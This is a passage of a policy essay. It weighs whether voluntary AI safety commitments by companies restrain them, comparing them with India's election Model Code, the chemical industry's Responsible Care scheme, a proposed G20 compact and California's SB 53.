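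The Compact could still restrain most of the leading developers at the same time, which no company can do alone, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no such promise. A government that signed the Compact would also have legal power over its own companies, while a company that signs a safety pledge has no such power over its rivals. The Compact's effect would depend on whether governments used that power, and the first signs may come from what each one has to report to the others.

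### Where the comparison with elections fails

An AI company might lose very little from a breach that would make a political party lose an election. Voters judge parties on a fixed date, and a party that loses can be out of office for years, whereas customers and investors make decisions about AI companies every day but never all at once. Customers also tend to punish products that work badly, not products that work well but put other people at risk.

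Most breaches of the Model Code are also easy to see, because thousands of people hear an offensive speech. When an AI company skips a safety test, perhaps ten people know. In the first section's example, an actor who was noticed nine times in ten faced an expected cost of 12.6 and obeyed. If the chance of being noticed fell to two in ten and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be 2.8, below the gain of 10 from breaking the rule. Better detection probably matters more for AI companies than heavier penalties, at least at first.

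The Model Code binds all the parties in an election from the same moment, whereas AI companies signed different promises at different times, and some signed none. AI companies also have less reason to accept shared limits than parties that expect to alternate in office. A leading AI company may worry about falling behind, but it does not expect a vote to give its competitors control of its resources.

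The most important difference is that India's Election Commission already had constitutional powers when it began to enforce the Model Code, whereas no institution had comparable powers over AI companies when they made their promises in 2023. The Indian experience is therefore weak evidence about codes that no powerful body backs, and Responsible Care is a closer comparison for those.

Mistakes in AI can also be harder to undo. The Commission can order a new vote if someone captures a polling booth, but nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread. However, an AI regulator would have far fewer parties to watch, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while India's elections involve thousands of candidates.

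### Are voluntary commitments still worth having?

Voluntary commitments can take effect much faster than laws. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had published a safety framework by early 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Because AI changes so quickly, a modest commitment made now may prevent more harm than a strict law that takes effect after the danger has arrived.

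Companies can also learn from promises that turn out to be badly designed, as Anthropic did when its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a legislature had written Anthropic's early thresholds into law in 2023, companies might have spent years complying with tests that were no longer a good measure of risk.

Lawmakers could also draw on the promises when writing legislation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already done, so a company could hardly claim that the rule was impossible to follow. Without the voluntary frameworks, the state would have had to invent the requirement and would probably have met more resistance.

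One reason for doubt is that promises may calm the public without making anyone safer. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry. That harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, Responsible Care. Over roughly the same period, members of Responsible Care were cutting pollution no faster than other firms. If a code does more to protect an industry's reputation than to change its conduct, legislators will feel less pressure to act, and the companies with the worst records will have the most to gain from joining.

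Britain may be an example. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. Negotiations over the Manchester Compact could easily take up much of 2027. In the United States, Congress has not turned the White House commitments of 2023 into federal law. It might have failed to do so even without them, because lawmakers disagree about AI and the industry lobbies against strict rules.

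One drawback of using company promises as a draft for legislation is that legislators may never ask for what the companies refused to promise. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, much as the voluntary frameworks did.

The argument about delay is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without the commitments. The benefits of speed are easier to see, although most so far are published documents. A fixed expiry date would keep much of the benefit and reduce the risk of delay. For instance, governments could accept commitments for 18 months and pass a law in advance that would make the same text binding afterwards unless the legislature voted for something else. Companies would then have a reason to write rules they would accept as law, and those rules would become law even if the legislature took no further action.
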